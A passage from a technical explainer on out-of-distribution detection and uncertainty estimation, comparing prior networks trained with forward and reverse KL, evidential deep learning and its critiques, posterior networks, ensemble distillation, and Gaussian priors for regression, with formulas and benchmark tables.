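A detector based on MSP or entropy can't distinguish the first two rows, but their mutual information differs by a factor of about 80. A second measure is differential entropy, the entropy of the Dirichlet density itself, which is greatest when the Dirichlet is flat. It usually agrees with mutual information, but the cases where they disagree turned out to matter.

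### The 2018 loss

Ulmer and colleagues stress that these shapes are ideals that ordinary training doesn't produce. Malinin and Gales therefore trained for them explicitly, with one target Dirichlet for ID data and another for outliers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{Dir}(\hat\alpha^{(y)})\,\big\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha(x))\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha(x'))\big]$$

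The ID target $\hat\alpha^{(y)}$ is a narrow Dirichlet near the correct class. Its precision is a number the developer chooses, such as 100 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for MNIST, and its mean leaves a little probability for the other classes because all concentrations have to be positive. The outlier target is flat. Both terms have an exact formula, so training requires no sampling:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{Dir}(a)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(b)\big]=\log\frac{\Gamma(a_0)}{\Gamma(b_0)}+\sum_k\log\frac{\Gamma(b_k)}{\Gamma(a_k)}+\sum_k(a_k-b_k)\big(\psi(a_k)-\psi(a_0)\big)$$

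For CIFAR-10, Malinin and Gales used CIFAR-100 images as outliers and added the ordinary cross-entropy to the loss. The prior network's differential entropy detected house numbers, scenes and TinyImageNet (small photographs of objects from 200 classes) with an AUROC of 94.6% to 98.5%, compared with 87.5% to 90.1% for an ordinary classifier's MSP. But the prior network's own MSP did nearly as well, at 94.3% to 98.1%. Almost all the improvement therefore appeared in the class probabilities, where any improvement from OE would also appear. Malinin and Gales attribute this to the datasets, whose classes hardly overlap, leaving little data uncertainty that could be confused with other kinds.

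One experiment added strong random noise to handwritten digits, in both training and testing, and used characters from other alphabets as the OOD inputs. The noise lowered the AUROC of an ordinary classifier's entropy from 98.8% to 58.4%, while the prior network's differential entropy stayed at 99.8%. Prior networks were designed for this kind of case, and the result is impressive. However, the same network's mutual information had an AUROC of 22.3%, far worse than guessing, so by that measure the noisy digits seemed less familiar than the foreign characters.

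### Why the direction of the divergence matters

In *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, Malinin and Gales (2019) found that such failures come from a fault in how their own loss handles inputs with more than one plausible label. Suppose an input belongs to the first of three classes half the time and to the second the other half. The 2019 targets give the correct class a concentration of $\beta+1$ and each other class a concentration of 1, where $\beta$ is a strength the developer sets. With $\beta=100$, training pulls the input towards (101, 1, 1) half the time and towards (1, 101, 1) the other half.

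For the 2018 loss, with the target first (forward KL), the average over labels is, up to a constant,

$$\mathrm{KL}\Big[\sum_c P(c\mid x)\,\mathrm{Dir}(\beta^{(c)})\,\Big\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha(x))\Big]$$

where $\beta^{(c)}$ is the target for class $c$. The first argument is a mixture with a peak in each of two corners. Forward KL is very large wherever the target has density and the model has almost none, so the model has to cover both peaks. A single Dirichlet can do this only with concentrations below one, which push its density out to the edges and corners.

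Exchanging the arguments (reverse KL) gives a different average:

$$\sum_c P(c\mid x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha(x))\,\big\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\beta^{(c)})\big]=\mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha(x))\,\big\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\bar\beta)\big]+\text{const},\qquad \bar\beta=\sum_c P(c\mid x)\,\beta^{(c)}$$

Reverse KL averages the logarithms of the target densities. The logarithm of a Dirichlet density is linear in its concentrations, apart from a normalising constant, so this also averages the concentrations. The result is still a single Dirichlet, here (51, 51, 1), which is what someone would believe after seeing 50 examples of each of the first two classes.

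The best single Dirichlet under forward KL must match the mixture's average value of $\log\mu_k$ for every class. Its parameters have no simple formula, but solving these equations numerically gives about (0.28, 0.28, 0.17).

| | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Outlier target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrations | 51, 51, 1 | 0.28, 0.28, 0.17 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Precision | 103 | 0.73 | 3 |
| Prediction | 0.495, 0.495, 0.010 | 0.386, 0.386, 0.229 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
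| Mutual information | 0.009 | 0.62 | 0.265 |
| Differential entropy | −5.2 | −4.3 | −0.7 |

Under forward KL, the ambiguous but familiar input has more than twice the mutual information of an outlier, and the third class, which is never correct, gets 23% of the probability. Differential entropy still correctly ranks the outlier as more uncertain, because the outlier's density is flat while the familiar input's is concentrated in the corners. This probably explains how the 2018 network could detect noisy digits almost perfectly by differential entropy and fail badly by mutual information.

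Malinin and Gales saw the same pattern in a small experiment with three overlapping clusters of points and a thin shell of outliers around them. With forward KL, mutual information was higher along the class boundaries than outside the data. With reverse KL, it was low throughout the data and high outside. Data uncertainty under reverse KL was highest where the clusters overlapped.

### What an ideal prior network outputs

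Adding the outliers to the reverse-KL average takes one more step. The outlier target has a concentration of one for every class, and its share of the average is $1-s(x)$, where $s(x)$ is the ratio of densities from the uniform-target formula. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the result is

$$\alpha_k(x)=1+\beta\,s(x)\,P(k\mid x),\qquad \alpha_0(x)=K+\beta\,s(x)$$

The precision depends only on $s(x)$, and the proportions between the classes depend on both $s(x)$ and the ordinary class probabilities. This solves the problem of the coins and poker chips. With 20 countries and a strength of 100, the common side of a coin gets a concentration of 6 for every country, and a poker chip gets 1. Both predictions are uniform, but the coin has a precision of 120 and a mutual information of 0.08, while the chip has a precision of 20 and a mutual information of 0.40.

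The ideal precision is equivalent, by the standard of Bitterwolf and colleagues, to a binary classifier that separates ID data from training outliers. A prior network's single output therefore provides roughly the same information as an ordinary classifier and that binary classifier together. It also misses the unfamiliar inputs that the binary classifier would miss. The next section discusses whether a precision that the developer set through $\beta$ reflects anything the network has learned.

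A prior network's class probabilities are a weaker warning of unfamiliar inputs than OE's. With ten classes and $s(x) = 1/2$, an input that an ordinary classifier would give 95% has an ideal confidence of 52.5% under OE, but $(1+47.5)/60$, or about 81%, under the prior network. OE would be better for a user who reads only the top probability.

The number of classes also matters. With 100 classes and a strength of 100, even an unambiguous familiar image has an ideal confidence of only 101/200, or about 50%, and its precision is just twice that of an outlier. A larger strength would widen the gap in principle, but Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2020) report in *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples* that larger values make the network harder to train.

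### Results with reverse KL

The 2019 paper compared classification errors without added cross-entropy. The last column shows results for an ensemble of five ordinary networks, and a dash means Malinin and Gales give no figure.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 4.3% | 5.7% | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.0% | 14.7% | 7.5% | 6.6% |
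| CIFAR-100 | 30.4% | – | 28.1% | 26.9% |
| TinyImageNet | 41.7% | – | 40.3% | 36.9% |

Reverse KL removed the drop in accuracy. The 14.7% error makes the original method look worse than it was, since the 2018 network, with cross-entropy added to its loss, had an error of 8.5% on CIFAR-10. The clear gain from reverse KL is that a prior network no longer needs the added cross-entropy to classify well.

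Malinin and Gales used mutual information as the detection score. They used CIFAR-100 as the training outliers for the CIFAR-10 networks and TinyImageNet for the CIFAR-100 network. The table shows AUROC.

| ID data | OOD data | Ensemble | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 89.5 | 97.8 | 98.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes (LSUN) | 93.2 | 91.6 | 95.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 90.3 | 92.4 | 95.7 |
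| CIFAR-100 | House numbers (SVHN) | 78.9 | – | 84.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Scenes (LSUN) | 85.6 | – | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 76.5 | – | 57.8 |

On CIFAR-10, reverse KL was better than forward KL on all three test sets, though by only 0.4 points on house numbers, which is well within the spread between runs. Unlike the prior networks, the ensemble was trained without outliers, so its lower scores don't show that a Dirichlet is better than a uniform target.

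In the last row, the prior network barely beat guessing at telling CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images, while the ensemble reached 76.5%. Malinin and Gales blame the classifier and the training outliers rather than the loss. They suggest that a more accurate classifier would better capture what is in-distribution, and that a different outlier dataset would provide a better contrast.

The formula for the ideal precision supports the second part of that explanation. If CIFAR-10 images resemble CIFAR-100 images more than they resemble TinyImageNet images, their density ratio is high and the network should give them a high precision. The binary classifier of Bitterwolf and colleagues failed in much the same way on CIFAR-100 images after training with OpenImages as outliers. A poor choice of outliers cannot affect an ensemble trained without them. The choice of outliers may also explain the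 perfect score on scenes, which could happen to share some easily detected feature with TinyImageNet.

Later reviews treat this dependence as the main weakness of the approach. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) concludes that the performance of prior networks is limited by how well their training outliers represent the inputs met in use. It contrasts them with posterior networks, a 2020 method that estimates the density of the ID features and needs no outliers. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) warns that outliers may be unavailable and that training on some kinds doesn't guarantee robustness to others. Prior networks are still used, however. *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (2025) applies reverse-KL training to malware classification and lists the need for OOD data among its difficulties.

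### Pushing outliers below one

Nandy and colleagues argued that reverse KL still leaves ambiguous familiar inputs too close to outliers. They compared two Dirichlet distributions with a precision of 102. One, with parameters (0.01, 0.01, 101.98), represents a confident prediction and has a mutual information of 0.0008. The other, with parameters (34, 34, 34), represents an input with complete class overlap, and its mutual information is about twelve times higher, at 0.0097. They reasoned that the network could confuse such inputs with outliers, since training also produces flat predictions for outliers.

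The example overstates the difference the loss itself produces. Under the 2019 targets, the ideal output for a confident input is (101, 1, 1), with a mutual information of 0.008, nearly the same as for complete overlap. But trained networks don't reach the ideal. In experiments by Nandy and colleagues, the mutual information of a reverse-KL network detected misclassified CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 88.7%, almost as well as its MSP did (89.6%). A pure measure of unfamiliarity should do much worse, unless most of the misclassified images are also unusual.

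To fix this, Nandy and colleagues give outliers concentrations well below one. The Dirichlet's density then gathers in the corners, so each vector drawn from it puts nearly all its probability on one class, but the class varies between draws. For three classes, concentrations of (3, 3, 3) give a mutual information of 0.10, while (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) gives 0.84, close to the maximum of $\log 3$. Forward KL produced a similar shape unintentionally for ambiguous familiar inputs, whereas Nandy and colleagues produce it deliberately and only for outliers.

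Setting a target of 0.1 in the reverse-KL loss doesn't achieve this reliably. When they tried it on CIFAR-100, detection got worse, and the concentrations often came out on both sides of one. They therefore dropped the Dirichlet targets and used two simpler losses:

$$L_{\text{in}}=-\log p_y-\frac{\lambda_{\text{in}}}{K}\sum_k\sigma(z_k),\qquad L_{\text{out}}=H(u,p)-\frac{\lambda_{\text{out}}}{K}\sum_k\sigma(z_k)$$

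The sigmoid $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ rises from zero to one. With both weights at zero, the losses are those of OE. A positive $\lambda_{\text{in}}$ raises the logits of familiar inputs, and a negative $\lambda_{\text{out}}$ lowers those of outliers, so their concentrations fall below one. The cross-entropy terms control the prediction and the sigmoid terms control the precision, much as the energy loss controls the size of the logits. Using the precision itself instead of the sigmoids doesn't work, because the precision grows exponentially with the logits and soon dominates the task loss.

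Nandy and colleagues trained all the methods on the same data with the same type of network. The outliers were images from the other CIFAR dataset for the CIFAR classifiers and 25,000 random ImageNet photographs for the TinyImageNet classifiers. The table shows AUROC, computed from MSP for OE and from mutual information for the other methods.

| ID data | OOD data | OE | Reverse KL | Positive $\lambda_{\text{out}}$ | Negative $\lambda_{\text{out}}$ |
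|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 98.2 | 97.8 | 98.0 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes (LSUN) | 98.4 | 98.7 | 98.3 | 99.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 89.5 | 83.8 | 92.2 | 94.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Scenes (LSUN) | 92.2 | 89.3 | 95.0 | 96.5 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 91.3 | 82.8 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| TinyImageNet | Textures | 95.8 | 91.2 | 98.4 | 98.7 |

The reverse-KL network matched OE on CIFAR-10 but did clearly worse on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which have more classes. So the original kind of prior network was no better than OE as a detector here, and its more elaborate loss may have hurt detection. The new loss with a negative $\lambda_{\text{out}}$ did better than both in every row. With a positive $\lambda_{\text{out}}$, it did better than both on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet but slightly worse than OE on CIFAR-10.

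For networks trained on CIFAR-100, the improvement came from using the precision. With a negative $\lambda_{\text{out}}$, the network's MSP had an AUROC of 89.2% on TinyImageNet images, about the same as OE's, while its mutual information had 94.5%. This is good evidence that the precision can carry information that the class probabilities lack. When the training set was TinyImageNet, however, the MSP also rose far above OE's, to 99.7% on CIFAR-10 images, so the new terms must have changed the predictions as well.

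Concentrations below one account for little of the gain. With $\lambda_{\text{in}}$ at 0.5 and no sigmoid term on outliers, the CIFAR-100 network had an AUROC of 93.6% on TinyImageNet and 95.9% on scenes. Making $\lambda_{\text{out}}$ negative raised each by less than one point. Most of the benefit seems to come from raising the precision of familiar inputs, which doesn't follow from the argument about ambiguous inputs and outliers.

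A Dirichlet with its density in the corners also has a practical drawback. Its differential entropy is very low, sometimes lower than that of a confident prediction. Differential entropy, the score that worked best in 2018, can therefore rate unfamiliar inputs as more certain than familiar ones. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC for detecting TinyImageNet images was 6.0%, compared with 97.7% for the reverse-KL network. Users need to know which loss trained a prior network before choosing how to interpret its output.

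Nandy and colleagues also compared their method with a plain binary classifier trained on the same ID data and outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the two were within half a point of each other on scenes, textures and TinyImageNet. With CIFAR-100, where the training outliers came from only ten classes, the prior network had an AUROC of 94.5% on TinyImageNet and 85.2% on textures, compared with 84.8% and 65.4% for the binary classifier. The prior network's figures are the best of several scores, which favours it a little but can't explain the whole gap. The binary classifier wasn't trained to tell the 100 classes apart, and Bitterwolf and colleagues found that a binary classifier detected outliers better when it shared a network with an ordinary classifier. Some of the prior network's lead may therefore come from learning both tasks at once, which doesn't require a Dirichlet.

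## Does a predicted Dirichlet show what the model does not know?

A prior network needs outliers to learn where its precision should be low. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) tried to do without them in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*. Their method, evidential deep learning (EDL), also outputs a Dirichlet but trains only on the task's own labelled examples. Both EDL and prior networks raise the question of whether a precision learned from class labels can measure how much a model knows.

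### Learning to count evidence

For each class, an EDL network outputs a number $e_k\ge 0$, called the evidence for that class. The Dirichlet's concentrations are $\alpha_k=e_k+1$, and their sum $S$ is the precision. Following Dempster–Shafer theory, an extension of Bayesian probability in which some belief can remain unassigned, Sensoy and colleagues define

$$b_k=\frac{e_k}{S},\qquad u=\frac{K}{S}$$

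where $b_k$ is the belief in class $k$ and $u$ is the unassigned remainder, which they use as the uncertainty. With ten classes and 40 units of evidence for one of them, $S$ is 50, the belief in that class is 0.8 and $u$ is 0.2. With no evidence at all, the Dirichlet is flat and $u$ is 1.

The main part of the loss is the expected squared error of a probability vector drawn from the Dirichlet. With $\hat p_k=\alpha_k/S$ and $y_k$ equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, it is

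$$\sum_k\left[(y_k-\hat p_k)^2+\frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{S+1}\right]$$

The second term is the variance, which shrinks as evidence grows. Sensoy and colleagues also tried losses based on cross-entropy, but these produced excessive beliefs and less stable results.

To discourage misleading evidence, they add a penalty:

$$\lambda_t\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{Dir}(\tilde\alpha)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big]$$

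Here $\tilde\alpha$ is a copy of $\alpha$ with the correct class's concentration reset to one, so evidence for the correct class is not penalized. If the first of three classes is correct, concentrations of (41, 1, 1) receive no penalty, while (41, 6, 1) are reset to (1, 6, 1) and receive a penalty of 1.50 at full weight. The weight $\lambda_t$ rises from zero to one over the first ten passes through the data, which gives the network time to learn the classes before the penalty can flatten its output.

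Sensoy and colleagues expected high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs because they thought evidence came from patterns in the input. For example, a digit classifier might learn that a large circle is evidence for a 0. An input with none of the learned patterns should then produce no evidence, and the penalty trains the network to reduce the evidence it produces for examples it can't classify correctly. However, the loss is computed only on training examples, so it doesn't penalise evidence on unfamiliar inputs. The classifier might therefore produce evidence for a 0 when given a photograph of a bicycle wheel, which also contains a large circle.

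When Sensoy and colleagues rotated an image of a 1, an ordinary network confidently classified it as a 2 at angles between 60 and 100 degrees, while EDL's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees. They also trained networks on digits and tested them on letters, and trained on five CIFAR-10 classes and tested on the other five. Both times, EDL's predictions had higher entropy on the unfamiliar images than those of an ordinary network, an ensemble and several Bayesian methods. Its accuracy on the five known CIFAR-10 classes was 83%, against 76% for the ordinary network. But the entropy comparisons cover only the unfamiliar images, so a network that was less confident about everything would also have done well. They also use the entropy of the mean prediction, which doesn't show whether the precision adds anything.

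Solving for the output that minimises the loss shows what $u$ measures on familiar inputs. The table is for two classes, unlimited data and a penalty at full weight.

| True probability of the likelier class | Best concentrations | Predicted probability | $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.12, 1.12 | 50% | 0.89 |
| 80% | 2.9, 1 | 74% | 0.52 |
| 95% | 9.0, 1 | 90% | 0.20 |
| 100% | no upper limit, 1 | 100% | 0 |

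Even with unlimited training data, an input on which the classes overlap completely has a $u$ of 0.89, which is close to total ignorance. In this setting, $u$ depends only on how much the classes overlap, which is data uncertainty.

Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, found a symptom of this in trained networks. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, with an EDL loss on tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews, then gave simple models only the precision $S$. In some text tasks, these models predicted the correct class as accurately as the full classifier. Davies and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, which removes evidence where classes overlap and so lowers the precision for classes the network often gets wrong. The effect was absent or very weak in prior networks and in EDL-GEN, a variant of EDL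 that generates its own outliers.

### What class labels leave undetermined

Training with outliers may remove that symptom, but a more general objection remains. Suppose someone tosses a coin repeatedly to find its probability of heads. A distribution over possible probabilities describes their belief, and it should get narrower with more tosses because each one gives some information about the true probability.

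Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, point out that the data contain no correct value for the Dirichlet a model predicts. Fitting a Dirichlet in the usual way requires many probability vectors drawn for the same input, but each input has only one true vector. Training instead compares one prediction with one label at a time, and neither shows how many labels came before.

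One way to train the model is to minimize the average log loss of probability vectors drawn from its predicted distribution, with no penalty. Log loss is convex, so moving all of the distribution's weight to its mean never increases the average loss. After seven heads in ten tosses, the best prediction therefore puts all its weight on a 0.7 probability of heads, the same as after 700,000 heads in a million tosses.

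A penalty on narrow distributions prevents this collapse but replaces it with a fixed width. Let $f_k$ be the share of observations in class $k$, $Q$ the predicted distribution and $\lambda$ the weight on its entropy. The objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim Q}\Big[-\sum_k f_k\log\mu_k\Big]-\lambda H(Q)$$

Up to a constant, this is $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from $Q$ to the density proportional to $\prod_k\mu_k^{f_k/\lambda}$. The minimum is therefore that density, a Dirichlet with concentrations $1+f_k/\lambda$. The number of observations doesn't appear in it. For a coin that lands heads half the time, a Bayesian who starts from a flat distribution and a learner with $\lambda=0.01$ reach these results:

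| Tosses | Bayesian concentrations | Mutual information | Penalised-loss concentrations | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6, 6 | 0.040 | 51, 51 | 0.0049 |
| 100 | 51, 51 | 0.0049 | 51, 51 | 0.0049 |
| 1,000 | 501, 501 | 0.0005 | 51, 51 | 0.0049 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,001, 500,001 | 0.0000005 | 51, 51 | 0.0049 |

A prior network trained with reverse KL has the same problem. Its ideal concentrations on familiar inputs are $1+\beta P(k\mid x)$, which is the same formula with $\beta=1/\lambda$, and Malinin and Gales set $\beta$ by hand. Setting $\beta$ to 100 treats each input as if the network had seen 100 labelled copies of it, whether the dataset has a thousand examples or a million. More data improves the estimate of the class probabilities, which moves the Dirichlet's centre, but leaves its target width unchanged. Training on outliers doesn't fix this, because it multiplies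 $\beta$ by the density ratio $s(x)$, which stays the same if the familiar and outlier datasets grow by the same factor.

Bengs and colleagues also tried to prove that no setting of $\lambda$ works, arguing that too large a value stops the distribution from settling on the truth and too small a value makes it collapse to a point whatever the sample size. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found an error in the proofs, which treat the differential entropy of a point as zero when it is minus infinity. With the correct value, a distribution that has collapsed to a point has infinite loss for any positive $\lambda$. The fixed width derived above doesn't depend on those proofs.

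In the simulation by Bengs and colleagues with $\lambda=1$, the entropy of the learned distribution fell from 9.6 after ten observations to 3.2 after 100,000 (a flat distribution has 9.97). This seems to contradict the objection, but the simulation may have weighted the penalty differently from the losses used for neural networks. The entropies depend almost entirely on the number of observations divided by $\lambda$: 6.5 for 100 observations with $\lambda=0.1$, 6.4 for 1,000 with $\lambda=1$ and 6.5 for 10,000 with $\lambda=10$. This would happen if the simulation counted the penalty once for the whole dataset, like a Bayesian prior, so that the data gradually outweighed it. The losses used for neural networks count it once per example, so more data does not reduce its influence.

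Shen and colleagues extend the fixed-target result to a wide class of methods. They show that the objectives of reverse-KL prior networks, posterior networks and belief matching differ only in the outlier term, and that each pulls the output towards a target that doesn't depend on the sample size. When they trained such networks on datasets of different sizes, accuracy on new ID images rose with more data, while the mutual information stayed almost constant.

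The measured data uncertainty also depended on $\lambda$, although it should depend only on the data. In the coin example, its true value is 0.693. The target gives 0.688 when $\lambda$ is 0.01 and 0.653 when $\lambda$ is 0.1.

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, compare the predicted distribution with a measurable reference. They imagine drawing many training sets of the same size, training an ordinary network on each, and recording how much the predictions for one input vary. They call this a pragmatic choice because there is no agreed definition of the correct uncertainty. The reference also depends on the architecture and training method.

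Their theorem for penalised losses is fairly weak. For any data distribution, it guarantees only that there is some penalty weight and some input for which the prediction differs from the reference, so a well-chosen weight might still work. Their experiment makes that less likely. They generated data with one input variable and two classes, trained 100 ordinary networks on fresh samples to estimate the reference, and compared it with evidential networks at penalty weights from 0 to 0.5. At every weight, the gap between the evidential networks and the reference was fairly large, both where there was training data and where there was none. The experiment used no outliers, so it tests EDL-style penalties rather than prior networks.

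Researchers have continued to work on these methods. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) and *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) both cite the critique by Shen and colleagues. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) addresses the calibration of classifiers that output distributions over class probabilities.

### Ranking inputs without calibrated uncertainty

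OOD detection only requires a prior network to rank outliers as less familiar than ID inputs, and the network can do this even if its precision overstates the evidence a hundredfold. Jürgens and colleagues accept this and suggest it probably explains why evidential methods do well on OOD detection.

Ulmer and colleagues give a small example that favours these methods. They trained an EDL network, an ensemble of 50 networks and a network with dropout (which randomly switches off units to produce varied predictions) to recognize three species of iris from petal length and width. For a point far from all three species, the EDL network output an almost flat Dirichlet, while the other two methods still favoured two of the species. This shows that a network can learn to do this without training on outliers, but the example covers only one point in a problem with two input variables.

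Shen and colleagues argue that such networks are really energy-based detectors. The targets correspond to margins in the energy loss, at $-\log\beta$ for familiar inputs and $-\log K$ for outliers. In their CIFAR-10 tests, reducing $\lambda$ always improved detection, down to 0.0001, the smallest value they tried. At that setting, the target treats every training image as if it came with 10,000 observations. That number makes no sense as a measure of what the model knows, but the setting widens the gap between the two targets.

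The ranking defence does not apply to comparisons among familiar inputs. Suppose one class has ten training examples, another has 10,000, and there are no outliers near either. The ideal precision is $K+\beta$ for both, although the network has much more to learn about the first. Developers therefore can't use the precision to decide where to collect more data. They also can't rely on a fixed rule such as "ask a person when mutual information exceeds 0.01", because changing $\beta$ would change which inputs trigger it.

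### Tying the precision to a density

Posterior networks, which Charpentier and colleagues proposed in 2020, try to make the precision reflect the amount of data. As Shen and colleagues describe them, they compute the concentrations from an estimated density of the ID features:

$$\alpha_k(x)=1+N_k\,q\big(f(x)\mid k\big)$$

Here $N_k$ is the number of training examples in class $k$, $f(x)$ is the feature vector and $q$ is the density that a separate model estimates for that class. If the density at some point is 0.01, a class with 1,000 examples contributes 10 units of evidence and a class with a million contributes 10,000. The density must integrate to one, so it can't be high everywhere in feature space, whereas an ordinary output layer can give any value on inputs that were not in the training data.

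The training loss works against this design, because its target is still $1+P(k\mid x)/\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.01$, an unambiguous input has a target of 100 units of evidence. A class with 1,000 examples reaches this target at a density of 0.1, and a class with a million reaches it at 0.0001. Since training also adjusts the features, the network can lower the density by spreading the larger class's features over more volume, so that both classes get the same evidence despite the extra data.

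In the detection tests by Shen and colleagues, neither posterior networks nor reverse-KL prior networks had a clear advantage over belief matching, which estimates no density and uses no outliers. They also found that density models can perform poorly even with a moderate number of features, and that prior networks were sensitive to the choice of architecture. A density over features also can't flag an unfamiliar input whose features land among those of a known class.

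### Distilling an ensemble

The objection depends on having only labels to learn from. An ensemble provides what is missing, because its members produce several probability vectors for the same input. Distillation trains a single network to output a Dirichlet that makes those vectors likely. With $M$ members whose predictions on input $x_i$ are $\mu^{(1)}_i,\dots,\mu^{(M)}_i$, the loss is

$$-\sum_i\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log\mathrm{Dir}\big(\mu^{(j)}_i\mid\alpha(x_i)\big)$$

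This is equivalent to forward KL, which worked badly for prior networks because their targets came from single labels. Malinin and Gales note that forward KL is sensible when samples from the real target distribution are available.

The precision now depends on the data instead of being set by the developer. With two classes, if the ensemble members' predicted probabilities for one class average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a Dirichlet with the same mean and variance has a precision of $0.25/0.05^2-1=99$. If four times as much data halves the standard deviation, as it would when estimating a coin's bias, the precision rises to 399.

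Shen and colleagues compared three ways to produce the varied predictions used for distillation. Two were existing methods, an ensemble and dropout, and the third was a new method that trains each member on a different random subset of the data. Models distilled from the ensemble and from the new method detected OOD inputs better than methods that learn from labels alone, especially on CIFAR-100. The new method's uncertainty also fell as the training set grew. The finished model is a single network, but the developer first has to train all the members, so training takes more compute.

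For distillation to work on unfamiliar inputs, the members must disagree there and the distilled network must reproduce that disagreement. Shen and colleagues assume that the members disagree but don't prove it. The loss above covers only training inputs, where the members mostly agree, so the distilled network's precision elsewhere is an extrapolation, as in EDL. A developer could add outliers to the distillation data, so that the members' predictions supply the targets instead of a hand-set flat Dirichlet, but the result would still depend on which outliers the developer chose.

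## How are predictions pulled towards a prior in regression and language models?

A regression model predicts a number, such as a flight's delay in minutes. Unlike a classifier, which can spread its probability evenly over a list of classes, it has no uniform target, because a density that is equal at every real number cannot integrate to one. The usual solution is a network that outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which define a normal (Gaussian) distribution over the answer.

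The entropy of a Gaussian is $\tfrac12\log(2\pi e\,\sigma^2)$, which grows without limit as $\sigma$ increases. If a penalty simply rewarded entropy on outliers, a wider prediction would always score better, so there would be no best one. The developer therefore has to choose a target Gaussian with a mean $\mu_0$ and a finite standard deviation $\sigma_0$. The mean and variance of the training labels are a natural choice. Among all Gaussians that ignore the input, the one with these values has the lowest average log loss on the training labels, which makes it the counterpart of the class prior in classification.

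### The KL divergence between two Gaussians

If $p$ is the prediction and $q$ the prior, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\log\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}-\frac12$$

For a prediction with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, and a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, this gives

$$\log 2+\frac{0.25+4}{2}-\frac12=0.693+2.125-0.5\approx 2.32\text{ nats}$$

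The distance between the means accounts for 2 of the 2.32 nats. Exchanging $p$ and $q$ raises the divergence to about 8.81, and the gap between the two directions grows quickly as the prediction becomes more confident:

| Prediction | $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 2, standard deviation 0.05 | 4.50 | 996.5 |
| Mean 2, standard deviation 0.5 | 2.32 | 8.81 |
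| Mean 2, standard deviation 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Mean 2, standard deviation 2.24 | 3.20 | 0.80 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 0 | 0 |

With the prior first, a narrow prediction in the wrong place gets an extremely large penalty, as a confident classifier does under $\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p)$. However, the model can avoid most of this penalty by widening its prediction without moving the mean, as the fourth row shows. With the prediction first, the best width is always $\sigma_0$, and widening the prediction further doesn't reduce the penalty for a distant mean.

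The mixture formula for classifiers has a counterpart here. If the penalty puts the prior first, the ideal Gaussian has the same mean and variance as the mixture of the ordinary prediction, with weight $s(x)$, and the prior, with weight $1-s(x)$:

$$\text{mean}=s\mu+(1-s)\mu_0,\qquad \text{variance}=s\sigma^2+(1-s)\sigma_0^2+s(1-s)(\mu-\mu_0)^2$$

In the example above, with $s=1/2$, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.27. The distribution is wider than both the ordinary prediction and the prior because a single Gaussian has to cover two different centres. A mean of 1, or of 0 on a pure outlier, looks like any other prediction, so the user also has to check the standard deviation to see that the model is uncertain.

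### Noise contrastive priors

Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*, applied such a penalty without collecting any outliers. Each training step works as follows:

1. The network predicts the labels of a batch of training examples, and the ordinary log loss measures its errors.
2. Random noise turns each input $x$ into a nearby input $\tilde x=x+\varepsilon$, which serves as an outlier.
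3. The network makes a prediction for $\tilde x$, and the penalty measures its divergence from a wide Gaussian.

The loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big[\mathcal N(\mu_y,\sigma_y^2)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde x)\big]\Big]$$

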